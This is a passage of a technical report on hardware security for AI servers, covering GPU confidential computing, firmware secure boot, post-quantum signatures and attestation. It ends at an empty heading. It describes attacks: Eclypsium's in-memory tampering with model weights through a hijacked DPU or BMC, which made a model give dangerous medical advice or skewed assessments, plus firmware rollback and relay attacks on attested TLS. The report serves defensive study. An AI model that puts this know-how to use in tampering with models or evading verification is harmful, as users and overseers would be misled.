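# Hardware-Rooted Security in AI Accelerators and Network Cards, and What It Costs in Speed

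## The parts of an AI server and the attackers these protections address

Hardware-rooted security bases a computer's protections on fixed code and secret keys inside a chip, below any software that an intruder or a dishonest operator could replace. In an AI data center, these chips are mainly the accelerators that do the arithmetic of AI models (NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs are the best known) and the network cards that connect servers. Such a chip can run only firmware (the low-level software of its own controllers) signed by its manufacturer. It can also produce a signed report of what it is running for a remote party to check, which is called attestation. It can encrypt the commands and data that cross its boundary, and it can issue reports on its own condition that the surrounding server cannot forge.

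These protections reduce speed by amounts ranging from negligible to severe, and operators often leave them off. Most public measurements of the slowdown concern NVIDIA hardware, and many come from NVIDIA or from firms that sell services built on its hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists Huawei, Graphcore and Google among the chip designers that have also built or announced comparable features.

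### One request through a server

NVIDIA's DGX B300 is a fair example of a current AI server. According to NVIDIA's specification, it has eight B300 GPUs with 288 GB of memory each, two Intel CPUs with 2 TB of memory between them, and ten network devices. Eight are ConnectX-8 cards, which attach directly to the GPUs and carry traffic to GPUs in other servers at up to 800 gigabits per second each. The other two are BlueField-3 DPUs, which are network cards with their own processors and operating system. They handle traffic on the storage and management networks.

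A chatbot question comes in through a network card and lands in the CPU's memory. A serving program on the CPU splits the text into tokens (word fragments, each represented by a number) and groups the request with those of other users. The tokens then cross PCIe, the standard link between a CPU and its devices, to a GPU. The GPU's memory sits in the same package as its processor and already holds the model's weights. If the model is too big for one GPU, the operator can split every layer across several of them, which is called tensor parallelism. The GPUs must then add up their partial results in each layer, an operation called an all-reduce, over NVLink, NVIDIA's faster link between GPUs. Each finished token goes back over PCIe to the CPU, which turns it into text and sends it out through the network card.

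The GPU does this work only when the CPU sends it commands. *Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018) describes how those commands arrive. A program on the CPU calls a library such as NVIDIA's CUDA, which converts each call into GPU commands and writes them to a buffer in the CPU's memory. The library then updates a register on the GPU, and the GPU's command processor fetches the new commands. One command might make a copy engine move a block of data. Another might be a kernel launch, which starts a function across the GPU's cores and contains the address of the function's code and its parameters. An attacker who can rewrite these commands can therefore choose what code runs and on which data, without breaking into the GPU.

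### Prefill and decode

A language model answers in two phases that load the hardware very differently. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once, stores intermediate results for every token in a key-value cache, and produces the first token of the answer. During decode, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time. Each step processes only the latest token and reads the cache for everything before it. If the server keeps the cache between rounds of a conversation, only the newly added text needs a prefill, as *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026) explains.

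*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the difference with a standard bound on speed, the roofline model:

throughput ≤ min(P, B × I)

Here P is the chip's peak arithmetic rate, B is its memory bandwidth, and I is the number of arithmetic operations the workload performs per byte fetched from memory. In prefill, the GPU uses each weight it fetches for every token in the prompt, so I is high and the arithmetic units limit the speed. In decode for a single user, the GPU has to fetch the weights again for each token, so I is low and the arithmetic units mostly wait for memory. Operators raise I by decoding many requests in one batch, which uses each fetch of the weights for all of them. Batching doesn't help with the key-value cache, since every request has its own.

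How much security protections slow a server depends on how often the CPU and GPU exchange messages. A long prefill involves heavy computation per command, so a small delay on each command adds little to the total time. Decode runs in short steps, each of which needs new commands and sends a token back. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, built a synthetic 36-layer model to study this. Its decode step took about 2.6 milliseconds with protections off and involved roughly 181 kernel launches, or one every 15 microseconds. At that pace, a few extra microseconds per launch would be noticeable. Protections can also slow prefill when several GPUs share a model, because its all-reduces move a lot of data over NVLink at once. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the confidential-computing vendor Confidential.ai, therefore report two delays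 for each test: time to first token, which is mostly prefill, and time per output token, which is mostly decode.

### Data, commands and management

Three kinds of traffic each need their own protection. Workload data includes prompts, answers, model weights, key-value caches and the partial results that GPUs exchange. Asad and Grunseid point out that on an unprotected server, prompts, generated tokens, caches and weights are all unencrypted in host memory and on the links during inference, where anyone with enough privilege can read them. Commands are the kernel launches and copy orders described above. They are small, but an altered command can do as much harm as stolen data.

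Nearly every data-center server contains a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer through which technicians operate the machine remotely. This management traffic runs on a path that users never see, and on the DGX B300 the BMC has its own one-gigabit network port. According to NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), someone logged in to a BMC can use the server as if sitting at its keyboard, update its startup firmware, switch its power, and access the GPUs' firmware updates, temperatures and performance counters. Whoever controls the management traffic may therefore control the machine, but there is so little of this traffic that protecting it barely reduces throughput.

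### Four cryptographic tools

A hash is a short, fixed-length value computed from a file. Changing a single bit of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. Comparing hashes is therefore a quick way to check whether a piece of firmware is exactly the expected version.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature from the file's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed that exact file.

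The person checking also needs to know whose public key they are using. They can learn this from a certificate, which is a signed statement that a given key belongs to a given device or company. The key that signed the certificate needs its own certificate, and so on up a chain that ends at a root key, usually the manufacturer's. The person checking has to trust the root key for some reason other than another certificate.

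Authenticated encryption hides a message and reveals any tampering with it. NVIDIA's GPUs use AES-GCM, a cipher that adds a short tag computed from the encrypted message and a key that both ends share. The receiver recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the two differ. Both ends also count messages and feed the count into the cipher, so if an attacker records a valid message and resends it later, the tags won't match. Nertney and Mandakolathur call the tag a "digital signature", but that is imprecise, because both ends hold the same key and either could have made the tag. A third party, such as an inspector, would need a true signature to verify which end sent a message.

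### The confidential VM, and the GPU outside it

Cloud customers usually rent virtual machines (VMs), several of which may share one physical server under the control of a program called the hypervisor. The hypervisor can ordinarily read everything inside a VM, but a confidential VM prevents this. With Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, the processor gives each confidential VM its own temporary key, and a circuit in the memory controller encrypts whatever the VM writes to its private memory (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*). The host still creates the VM, allocates its processor time and memory, and can stop it at any time. Reshetova and Bilbao stress in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* that the host also keeps full control of the traffic between the VM and its devices.

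For a disk or a network card, that control is tolerable because the VM encrypts its data before placing it in a staging buffer outside its private memory, where the device picks it up. The device only has to deliver the bytes, so it never needs the key. But a GPU has to compute on the data, so the data must at some point be unencrypted in its memory. Unless the GPU has a protected area of its own, the VM's data is confidential only as far as the PCIe slot. According to Red Hat, bringing a GPU inside the boundary requires that the hardware support it, someone switch it into confidential mode, the link to the CPU be secure, and the tenant attest the GPU before using it. Gu and colleagues note that an attacker who breaks into the confidential VM has effectively undone the GPU's protection too, because the VM holds the sensitive data first and has the authority to configure the GPU.

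In confidential mode, an NVIDIA GPU blocks outside access to a protected region of its memory but leaves the contents unencrypted. The design rests on an argument Volos and colleagues made in 2018. A CPU's memory modules connect to it over copper traces on the circuit board, which are easy to tap, whereas a server GPU's memory connects through silicon inside the package, which is very hard to open without destroying it. Leaving the memory unencrypted has a large effect on speed. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) found that a large matrix multiplication on a B300 ran at 99.8 percent of its normal rate in confidential mode, though a test of memory access fell to about 91 percent. Yin and Wang work for Phala, a vendor of confidential computing, and each result comes from a single run. Still, the main result fits the design, since the GPU does no encryption while it computes and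 most of the slowdown affects traffic that enters or leaves it.

Researchers designed confidential GPUs several years before anyone sold one. Graviton, a 2018 design from Microsoft Research and the University of Lisbon, changed the GPU's command processor so that the driver could not directly access a protected program's memory. Its designers could not alter NVIDIA's chips, so they emulated the new hardware and measured an overhead of 17 to 33 percent. *Heterogeneous Isolated Execution for Commodity GPUs* (Jang, Tang and colleagues, 2019) presented HIX, which left the GPU unchanged but moved its driver into a protected area of the CPU and modified the PCIe hardware so that a hostile operating system could not reroute the traffic. HIX had an average overhead of 26 percent, again measured partly under emulation, and did not defend against someone tapping the PCIe link or the GPU's memory. Gu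 and colleagues credit NVIDIA's Hopper generation with the first commercial solution. NVIDIA opened it for early access in July 2023 and for general use in February 2024. The next generation, Blackwell, added encryption of NVLink, and Red Hat counts the Rubin generation as the third.

### Who the attackers are

The mildest threat is another tenant of the same cloud. Ordinary isolation between virtual machines (VMs) already protects against much of this threat, and NVIDIA's confidential setups assign each GPU to only one VM at a time. The main remaining risk is that one customer could find data the previous one left in a GPU, so the GPU clears its state between tenants.

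Confidential computing exists chiefly to protect tenants from the host, which may have been taken over by an intruder or be run by a dishonest administrator. Gu and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the startup firmware, the host operating system, the hypervisor and the attached devices, and who can load different firmware onto a GPU, move it from one VM to another or reach it through the BMC. A tenant can distrust the host without suspecting the cloud company of malice. As Reshetova and Bilbao put it, host software is large and gives attackers many openings, so a tenant gains something by not having to rely on it. But Yin and Wang found that on a B300 server the host still runs the software that programs the switches between GPUs, and that a tenant cannot yet verify that software through attestation.

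Someone with physical access can also attach equipment to the wires. NVIDIA's threat model includes what the company calls basic physical attacks, such as inserting a device into the PCIe link or between the CPU and its memory modules. It excludes sophisticated physical attacks, which according to Gu and colleagues include opening the chip package to probe the connections inside. It also excludes denial of service by the host. Encryption cannot stop an operator from cutting the power, but doing so should not give the operator any data, because the keys disappear when the VM ends or the GPU resets.

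Both exclusions seem reasonable for a cloud customer, but less so when the attacker owns the chips. Governments might one day want AI developers to prove how much computing power went into a training run, or where their chips are, and a developer or a rival state might want to lie. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, observe that most chip security protects users from outsiders, while here "the users themselves could be attackers". Such an owner has the hardware for years and can open as many chip packages as the budget allows. O'Gara and colleagues borrow a scale of hostility that runs from owners who spend little on attacks and strongly fear discovery, through owners who spend heavily but still want to stay hidden, to owners who spend heavily and do not care who finds out.

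Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, concludes that a chip for this purpose need not be tamper-proof, which nobody can guarantee against a state. It must be tamper-evident, so that an inspector can see whether someone has interfered with it, as in nuclear inspections. This standard would deter owners who fear exposure. It would also make denial of service less of a concern, because an inspector would have a reason to visit if a chip stopped reporting. It would not restrain an owner who does not care about being caught. Today's chips do not clearly meet this standard. O'Gara and colleagues point out that existing components were designed for other threat models and need new testing before anyone relies on them against their owners. Ansari notes that the performance counters in current GPUs, an obvious source for measuring computing power, were built for debugging and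 can be accessed through firmware.

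## Firmware that resists tampering

The usual remedy for a hacked computer, wiping the disk and reinstalling the operating system, leaves the firmware unchanged because firmware mostly sits in separate memory chips on the circuit board. Firmware starts before the operating system, often on small processors that ordinary security software can't inspect, so an attacker who replaces it gains lasting access that is hard to detect. In 2019 Eclypsium, a company that sells firmware monitoring, demonstrated the problem on IBM's cloud and named it Cloudborne. Its researchers rented a physical server, made a harmless change to its BMC firmware, added a BMC user account and returned the machine. When they rented the same server again, IBM's cleaning process had removed the account but not the altered firmware.

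An attacker can hide malicious code in the firmware of many components in an AI server. The DGX B300's GPUs, network devices and BMC alone account for nineteen components with their own firmware. NVIDIA warns that BMCs often run outside normal security monitoring, and that a compromise can be difficult or even impossible to detect.

Firmware also enables many of the GPU's other protections. According to NVIDIA, when an H100 starts in confidential mode, its firmware clears the memory, sets up a hardware firewall against outside access, and only then opens the PCIe link. Malicious firmware could skip setting up the firewall.

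### How a Hopper GPU starts

Secure boot is the basic defense. A chip's first instructions come from read-only memory that the manufacturer fixed when it made the chip. This code must be unchangeable because nothing verifies it. It loads the next piece of firmware, verifies the signature on it, and hands over control only if the signature is valid. Each piece then does the same for the next.

NVIDIA added firmware protections over several GPU generations. It says firmware authentication began with Volta, its 2017 design, and calls the scheme "AES authentication", which implies a secret key inside the GPU rather than a true signature. Turing and Ampere added encrypted firmware, firmware revocation, and countermeasures against fault injection, in which an attacker briefly disturbs a chip's voltage or clock so that it skips an instruction such as the signature check. Hopper added a root of trust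 on the GPU die and measured boot, which records a hash of each boot stage so that it can later be reported to a remote party.

*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed outside account of how Hopper starts up. The researchers, at IBM and Ohio State University, could modify and observe only the GPU's kernel driver, the only open-source part of the system. Even their order of the start-up stages comes from a post on NVIDIA's developer forum.

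Some boards have a separate chip, Microchip's CEC1736, that serves as an external root of trust. It is the first to check the firmware of the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), a controller inside the GPU. The FSP's own read-only code then checks the same firmware again, so an attacker would have to defeat both checks. On boards without the external chip, only the FSP's code checks the firmware.

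The GPU System Processor (GSP) comes next. It handles much of the GPU's initialization and resource management. The driver supplies its firmware in two parts, a small first stage and a larger resource manager. The driver sends the FSP the first stage's memory address and hash, a public key and a signature. The FSP verifies these, presumably comparing the public key with a value it already trusts. It then starts the first stage, which fetches, authenticates and loads the resource manager. In another passage of the paper, the FSP verifies both parts, so the exact division of work is uncertain.

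The last controller is SEC2, which NVIDIA designed for confidential mode. It verifies certain signed commands and wipes memory. Gu and colleagues report that the GSP verifies and starts SEC2, but they could not observe this because it happens inside the GPU. They also do not know how NVIDIA installs or updates SEC2's firmware. They speculate that NVIDIA signs the firmware image and that the GSP checks it with a public key stored in hardware or in write-once memory. According to NVIDIA's patents, SEC2 switches the GPU into confidential mode, but a company presentation attributes this to the FSP. Gu and colleagues see no security consequence in this discrepancy because both controllers are trusted components.

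The researchers tested the firewall directly by reading the entire 16-megabyte window of addresses through which the host normally reaches a GPU's control registers. They read it four bytes at a time on two H100s, one in ordinary mode and one in confidential mode. In ordinary mode, 7.94 percent of the roughly 4.2 million reads returned a nonzero value, compared with 0.02 percent, or 1,042 locations, in confidential mode. The firewall evidently hides almost everything, but NVIDIA has not published what the remaining locations do, and the researchers ask it to.

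### Signed firmware can still be unsafe

Firmware with a valid signature may still contain a serious flaw. Suppose version 5 has one and version 6 fixes it. The signature on version 5 remains valid, so an attacker can reinstall that version and exploit the flaw. NVIDIA lists such rollback attacks among the threats that the H100's confidential mode addresses.

The standard defense adds a version number to the signed image and stores a minimum in the chip. The chip then runs an image only if:

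signature is valid, and image version ≥ minimum version

The minimum is usually stored in fuses, tiny circuit elements that the chip can burn once and never restore, so the number can rise but not fall. Once it rises, the operator cannot go back to firmware below it, even if the new version crashes or slows a particular workload. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to raise the minimum sparingly, and until they do, the chip will still start the older, flawed version.

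Revocation deals with other cases, such as the theft of a signing key. A thief can put any version number on a malicious image, so a minimum version does not stop it, and the chip has to reject the key itself. But a GPU that has not been updated since the key was revoked has no record of the revocation. For this reason, Gu and colleagues say that secure boot cannot guarantee that firmware is free of vulnerabilities or still approved, and they consider a remote check against current lists necessary. That check is more important on Hopper because the driver supplies the GSP's firmware, so whoever controls the driver chooses which signed version the GPU receives.

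### Protect, detect and recover

With secure boot alone, a device that finds a bad firmware signature refuses to start. This keeps malicious code from running but also takes the device out of service. An attacker who can corrupt firmware across a data center could therefore stop thousands of GPUs without getting any code to run on them.

*Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (SP 800-193), published in 2018 by the US standards agency NIST, asks for three capabilities. Protection means that a device accepts only authenticated updates and that nothing can write to its firmware by another route. Detection means that the device can identify unauthorized changes to its firmware, usually before running it. Recovery means that the device can restore a good copy from a source that the attacker could not also have corrupted.

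The guidelines cover a device's critical settings as well as its code, because an attacker who can't alter a security check may still be able to turn it off by changing a setting. Recovery must also comply with rollback protection. A firmware backup made at the factory may contain every flaw discovered since, so the device needs either a newer backup or an immediate update after restoring the old one.

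A separate security chip is well suited to detecting firmware tampering because it can check a device's firmware before the device starts. Microchip markets the CEC1736 for this purpose. NIST's firmware resiliency guidelines, SP 800-193, are not a certification scheme, so a claim of compliance usually rests on the vendor's word.

### Caliptra, an open root of trust

Gu and colleagues had to guess at parts of Hopper's boot chain because NVIDIA keeps the design secret. Caliptra is an attempt to avoid this secrecy. It is a small root of trust that a chip designer can build into a larger processor, and its circuit design and firmware are public. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA launched it in 2022 through the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-center designs.

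When a chip with Caliptra starts, Caliptra's read-only code verifies Caliptra's own firmware before anything else relies on it. The design supports two signatures on that firmware, one from the chip's manufacturer and one from its owner, such as a cloud company. When both are required, a thief who stole the manufacturer's key could not install firmware on a cloud company's chips without also having the company's key. Requiring both also helps inspectors who distrust the owner, because the owner cannot install its own version without the manufacturer's signature.

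Publishing the design of the root of trust lets outsiders search it for mistakes, but does not show whether a factory built the published circuit. Most of the firmware that runs on an accelerator is outside the root of trust and remains proprietary.

AI chips that use Caliptra must lag behind the specification, because a data-center chip takes years to go from design to sale. Hopper was already on the market when the first full release came out in 2024, so it relies on NVIDIA's own controllers. Caliptra's founders include the designers of the best-known GPUs and of Google's TPU, so later generations will probably use it widely. However, a company's support for the project does not prove that a particular accelerator contains Caliptra, or show which version it has.

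### Signatures that a quantum computer could forge

Most firmware signatures rely on RSA or elliptic curves. A large enough quantum computer could calculate the private key from the public one, letting its owner sign firmware that every affected chip would accept. No publicly known machine can do this. The danger is less immediate than for encrypted data, because an attacker can record encrypted data today and decrypt it years later but can't forge a signature until the machine exists. The threat still matters for chips sold in 2026 because they may remain in use into the 2030s.

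Unlike ordinary software, the first stage of secure boot can't switch to a new signature algorithm through an update, because its security depends on nobody being able to change it. If its read-only code accepts only elliptic-curve signatures, it will do so for the life of the chip. Later stages can adopt stronger algorithms, but this achieves little if an attacker can forge the stage that loads them. Device identity has the same problem. NVIDIA burns a unique elliptic-curve private key into the fuses of every H100, and no update can change the key's type.

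There are two families of replacements. LMS, which NIST approved in 2020, builds signatures entirely from a hash function. In a common configuration, the signer picks a set of secret random numbers and hashes each one 15 times, forming a chain of values. The ends of these chains form a one-time public key. To sign a file, the signer splits the file's hash into digits from 0 to 15. For each digit *d*, the signer reveals the value *d* steps along one chain. The verifier hashes that value another 15 − *d* times and checks that the result matches the published end. Nobody can run the hash backwards to produce the value for a smaller digit, and an added checksum prevents a forger from hashing the revealed values forward to sign larger digits.

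Each one-time key is safe for only one signature, so LMS joins 2^*h* of them in a hash tree and uses the root hash as the long-term public key. With *h* = 15, a manufacturer can sign 32,768 images. It must never reuse a one-time key. Relying on that rule would be risky for a busy web server, but it is manageable for a company that signs a few firmware releases a year in a guarded facility.

ML-DSA, which NIST standardized in 2024, avoids this bookkeeping. Its security depends on certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) being hard to solve, which is a newer assumption than the strength of a hash function. Its signatures are also larger, at 4,627 bytes for the highest security level, compared with about 1,600 for LMS in the configuration above and 96 for the elliptic-curve signatures now common in secure boot. These sizes matter little beside a firmware file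 of many megabytes, but they can burden a small controller with very little memory.

The US National Security Agency put firmware early in its plan for moving to quantum-resistant cryptography because hardware takes so long to replace. Under its 2022 timetable for national security systems, the agency prefers quantum-resistant firmware signatures from 2025 and requires their exclusive use by 2030. The first version of Caliptra can check an LMS signature alongside an elliptic-curve one, and the second adds ML-DSA. A chip that requires both an elliptic-curve and a quantum-resistant signature stays safe as long as either remains unbroken. In 2025 Microchip announced a controller family, the MEC175xB, with LMS and ML-DSA in hardware.

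A companion chip like this could also give some protection to an accelerator with older read-only code. On a board like Hopper's, where FSP firmware has to pass two checks, an external chip that required a quantum-resistant signature would stop a forgery that the GPU accepted. Someone with physical access to the board might be able to bypass the external chip, so an accelerator whose own first stage supports the new algorithms is safer.

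### The cost falls at start-up

Secure boot barely slows a running workload. The chip hashes each piece of firmware and verifies a signature before starting it, and does not repeat these checks for each kernel launch or token. If the checks add ten seconds, a generous estimate, and the operator restarts the server once a week, the loss is 10 seconds in 604,800, or less than 0.002 percent.

The share of time lost to startup grows when restarts are frequent. In confidential mode, the GPU has to restart after every tenant, so the same ten seconds would take up 1.7 percent of a ten-minute rental. For most operators, the larger burden is probably administrative, because they have to schedule firmware updates, move jobs off the affected machines, and accept that some updates are irreversible.

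### The Eclypsium and NVIDIA demonstration

A check that runs only at start-up also misses later changes. In October 2026 Eclypsium published an attack that relies on such changes, developed with NVIDIA's cooperation. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes the aim as showing how compromised infrastructure could affect a model's reasoning undetected by traditional security controls.

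The researchers altered a model's weights on an NVIDIA computing platform after the server had loaded them into memory. According to 何 (2026), in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*, one change made the model rate a Chinese invasion of Taiwan as more likely. In a second scenario, the altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. Eclypsium said that the attack would take under a minute and that users would notice nothing. Its report also considers models that write software, where a small change might favor "a specific insecure pattern" (quoted in Geller, 2026, *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*).

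Comparing the model file's hash with the expected value would not reveal this attack, because the attacker changes only the copy in memory. *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (International Business Times, 2026) quotes Eclypsium's term for this, an "integrity gap" between the model the server loaded and the one producing answers.

Kalaycı (2026), in *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir*, reports that the attack requires existing control of either a DPU or the server's BMC, and that certain security settings must be off. From the DPU, the attacker can then read and change code and data in the server's memory. BMC access is plausible, since TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* (2026) reports that scans found about 86,000 BMCs exposed to the internet, though these belong to servers of all kinds. Two independent hardware-security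 experts reviewed the work at CNN's request and found it credible. Their opinion carries more weight than Eclypsium's own because the company sells products against this kind of threat.

NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block them. It probably meant the IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which parts of memory each device can reach. With a correctly configured IOMMU, a hijacked DPU could reach only the buffers that the operating system had assigned to it, not the model's weights. But operators can't assume that the IOMMU is on. According to a report on a different attack, against two of NVIDIA's Ampere cards, BIOS settings disable it by default (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*).

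Secure boot on the DPU would have been a weaker defense. It should stop an intruder from installing permanent malicious firmware, but not from logging in with a stolen administrator password and misusing the approved software. A confidential VM with a GPU in confidential mode should block attacks through the DPU even if the host is misconfigured, because the processor and the GPU each enforce their own barrier. This combination should also protect against an intruder in the BMC, who might otherwise be able to turn off the IOMMU at the next restart.

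## How a device proves what it is running

Secure boot happens inside the machine, so a remote tenant cannot see whether it succeeded or whether the firmware it allowed to run has a known flaw. Attestation gives the tenant evidence on both points. The device hashes its firmware and settings, signs the list of hashes with a private key held in the chip, and sends the list out for comparison with values the manufacturer has published. A hostile host can withhold this report, but changing any hash in it would invalidate the signature.

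Three parties take part. The attester is the machine being examined, the verifier checks its evidence, and the relying party acts on the result, for instance by sending or withholding confidential data.

### From the fused key to the verdict

Gu and colleagues describe the procedure for NVIDIA's H100. At the factory, NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into the GPU's fuses and certifies it. Each time the GPU starts, it measures certain security fuses and derives a second key pair, the attestation key, from the measurements. The identity key is used to sign a certificate for the attestation key, which is then used to sign the reports. If the measured state changed, the GPU would derive a different attestation key and could not sign with the old one. NVIDIA's documents are inconsistent about whether SEC2 or the FSP does the signing, and about which of them switches on confidential mode.

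The verifier sends the GPU a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. NVIDIA's nonces are 32 bytes long, so a repeat is practically impossible. The GPU includes the nonce in the report it signs, which prevents a host from recording a good report and presenting it again later.

The report has 64 measurement records, each with a hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a group of settings. A separate block identifies the driver and firmware versions. The verifier uses the public attestation key to check the signature on the records and this block.

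That signature is only useful if the key belongs to a real NVIDIA GPU. The verifier confirms this through a chain of five certificates. The GPU supplies the first two, for its attestation key and its identity key. The driver supplies the other three: one for the NVIDIA authority that certified this GPU, one for the GPU model, and NVIDIA's root certificate. A compromised driver could supply a false root, so the verifier replaces that certificate with its own copy. It also checks with an NVIDIA server whether NVIDIA has revoked any certificate in the chain. In a sample result that Intel (2026) publishes for its own verification service, the GPU's certificates expire on December 31, 9999, so revocation is the only practical way to withdraw trust from a GPU.

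The verifier then needs to know what the 64 hashes should be. It reads the driver and firmware versions from the report and downloads NVIDIA's reference values for those versions, in files with their own signatures and certificate chains. The GPU passes if:

chain valid and unrevoked, signature valid, nonce returned = nonce sent, and *mᵢ* ∈ *Rᵢ* for every record *i*

Here *mᵢ* is the hash in record *i* and *Rᵢ* is the set of values NVIDIA allows for that hash. Once the check passes, the tenant can switch the GPU to its ready state and give it work.

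### Checking the CPU and GPU together

The GPU's report reaches the verifier through software in the tenant's VM. If nobody checked that software, a dishonest VM could forward the nonce to a good GPU in another server and present the resulting report as coming from its own GPU. The CPU's report contains a hash of the software that started in the VM, so the verifier can check it. Intel therefore says that attesting the GPU alone is not a complete confidential-computing solution, and recommends composite attestation, in which a verifier examines both reports.

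In Intel's version, a client program in the VM collects one report from the CPU and one from each of up to eight GPUs. Intel's service verifies the CPU report and forwards the GPU reports to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, which returns a signed token with its findings. Intel's service checks the signature and places NVIDIA's token inside its own token, so the relying party has a single document to examine.

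The relying party is often a key broker, a program that holds the decryption key for a model. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains the need for one. The processor's memory-encryption key is temporary and servers start and stop often, so any secret needed after a restart must come from elsewhere. Kubernetes, the usual system for running programs across many servers, gives secrets to any program with the right identity and relies on its own control software to assign identities. In a cloud, that software may belong to the host the tenant distrusts. Confidential AI sells an alternative that requires the program to present attestation evidence.

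In a typical release, the model's owner encrypts the weights and can then store the file on any disk, including the host's. The confidential VM starts, generates a key pair, and includes a hash of the public key in its CPU report. The broker checks the composite result against the owner's policy. If it matches, the broker encrypts the model's decryption key with the VM's public key, so that only that VM can recover it. If any check fails, the broker withholds the key and the host cannot decrypt the weights.

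### One pass and two failures

Intel's sample result covers two Blackwell GPUs with driver version 590.48.01 and start-up firmware version 97.00.D9.00.35. Both GPUs returned the right nonce, had secure boot on and debugging off, and produced measurements that matched NVIDIA's values. NVIDIA's server listed every certificate as good. The overall result is "true", so a broker with an ordinary policy would release the key.

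The server might instead be running an older firmware version with a known flaw. Secure boot accepts that version because NVIDIA signed it. The hashes may match too, because the verifier fetches the reference values for whatever version the report lists. A match therefore confirms only that the firmware is a true copy of that version. The check fails if NVIDIA has revoked the certificate behind the old reference values, or if the owner's policy requires a newer version. An owner who looks only at the overall result relies on NVIDIA to have revoked that certificate.

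In the other failing case, the firmware is current but the host has turned confidential mode off. The GPU's report covers its security settings, so their hash no longer matches an allowed value and the verifier rejects the report. There might not even be a report to reject, because Intel's client for C programs requires confidential mode to be on before it collects any evidence. In that case, the broker must treat the missing report as it would a bad one. If the host instead turns the mode off after the check, the change takes effect only when the GPU resets, which deletes the encryption keys and wipes the memory.

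### What a pass leaves open

Attestation can exclude firmware with known flaws, but a GPU whose firmware has an unreported flaw still passes every check.

Passing attestation also reveals nothing about how the model behaves. The GPU's 64 records cover firmware and configuration, so a model that gives dangerous advice does not change them. Eclypsium's alteration of weights already in memory would not change them either. An owner can add a hash of the model file to the VM's measured software, but this shows only which model the server loaded. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) extends the point to AI agents. Evidence about an agent's technical state does not show that it has the right permissions, that anyone is responsible for its actions, or that someone could still intervene.

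The report also omits the chip's location, although it includes a unique identifier for the chip. A tenant could accept only chips on a list from an approved data center, but participants in the relevant standards group have asked how a tenant would obtain a trustworthy list. Even a trustworthy list would not show that a chip had stayed in the data center.

### Evidence from the wrong machine

The lack of a location matters when a user must decide whether the machine that supplied the evidence is the one at the other end of the connection. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and several co-authors showed in 2026 that widely used designs do not establish that the two are the same machine.

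Most of these designs build on TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. In the opening handshake, the client picks a secret *x* and sends *gˣ*, while the server picks a secret *y* and sends *gʸ*. Both can then compute *gˣʸ*, but an eavesdropper cannot. The client and server use this shared value to derive one set of keys for the rest of the handshake and another for the application's data. The exchange does not show who the server is, so websites also use a certificate for the site's name. Attested TLS adds an attestation report, which many designs send during the handshake.

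*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) examines what happens when identity is ambiguous in such a protocol. Slides from FOSDEM (2026), a software conference in Brussels, summarize the resulting diversion attack. If a design omits the web certificate, nothing authenticates the server's name, because the report doesn't cover it. An attacker can then send the client to a different machine in another data center, which produces a valid report. An attacker who controlled that data center would have plenty of time to tamper with the hardware.

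Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet then assumed that designers had fixed diversion, and looked for relay attacks, in which the attacker's machine cannot produce a valid report and passes on one from a real confidential VM. The attacker first steals the private key that the VM uses in its handshakes. When a client connects to the attacker's machine, the attacker forwards the client's nonce to the VM and receives a fresh report that covers the VM's public key. The attacker sends this report to the client and completes the handshake with the stolen key. The report is valid and the key matches, so the client starts sending data to the attacker.

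Designers had tried to prevent this by binding the report to the connection, which means including a value from the handshake in the signed report. The researchers tested seven such bindings with ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks.

| Value included in the report | Where it is used |
|---|---|
| 1. Client's random number from the TLS handshake | No listed system |
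| 2. Client's attestation nonce | No listed system |
| 3. Early exporter, a value available before the two ends share a new secret | No listed system |
| 4. Server's public key | No listed system |
| 5. Values 2 and 3 | No listed system |
| 6. Values 2 and 4 | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI 0.8.2, Meta's updated specification, a Confidential Computing Consortium project |
| 7. Values 2, 3 and 4 | A 2024-era design proposed to the IETF, the internet's main standards body |

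All seven failed because none includes *gˣʸ* or anything derived from it, so an attacker with the stolen key can forward or compute every value the client expects. Sardar and colleagues conclude that a report sent during the handshake may never be able to authenticate the keys that later encrypt the application's data, because those keys do not exist yet.

The attacker must first steal the key, which is difficult. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, the entry for this flaw in the US National Vulnerability Database, an attacker could extract the key through physical access to the server or through side channels, which leak secrets through effects such as timing. Sardar and colleagues add a third route, weak random numbers. Some AMD Zen 5 processors could return poorly randomized values while signaling success, which might make a key guessable, though the researchers do not show that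 this happened in any attested-TLS system. Stealing the key would be hard for a remote criminal but easier for a dishonest host, the main attacker that confidential computing is meant to stop.

### How vendors and the IETF responded

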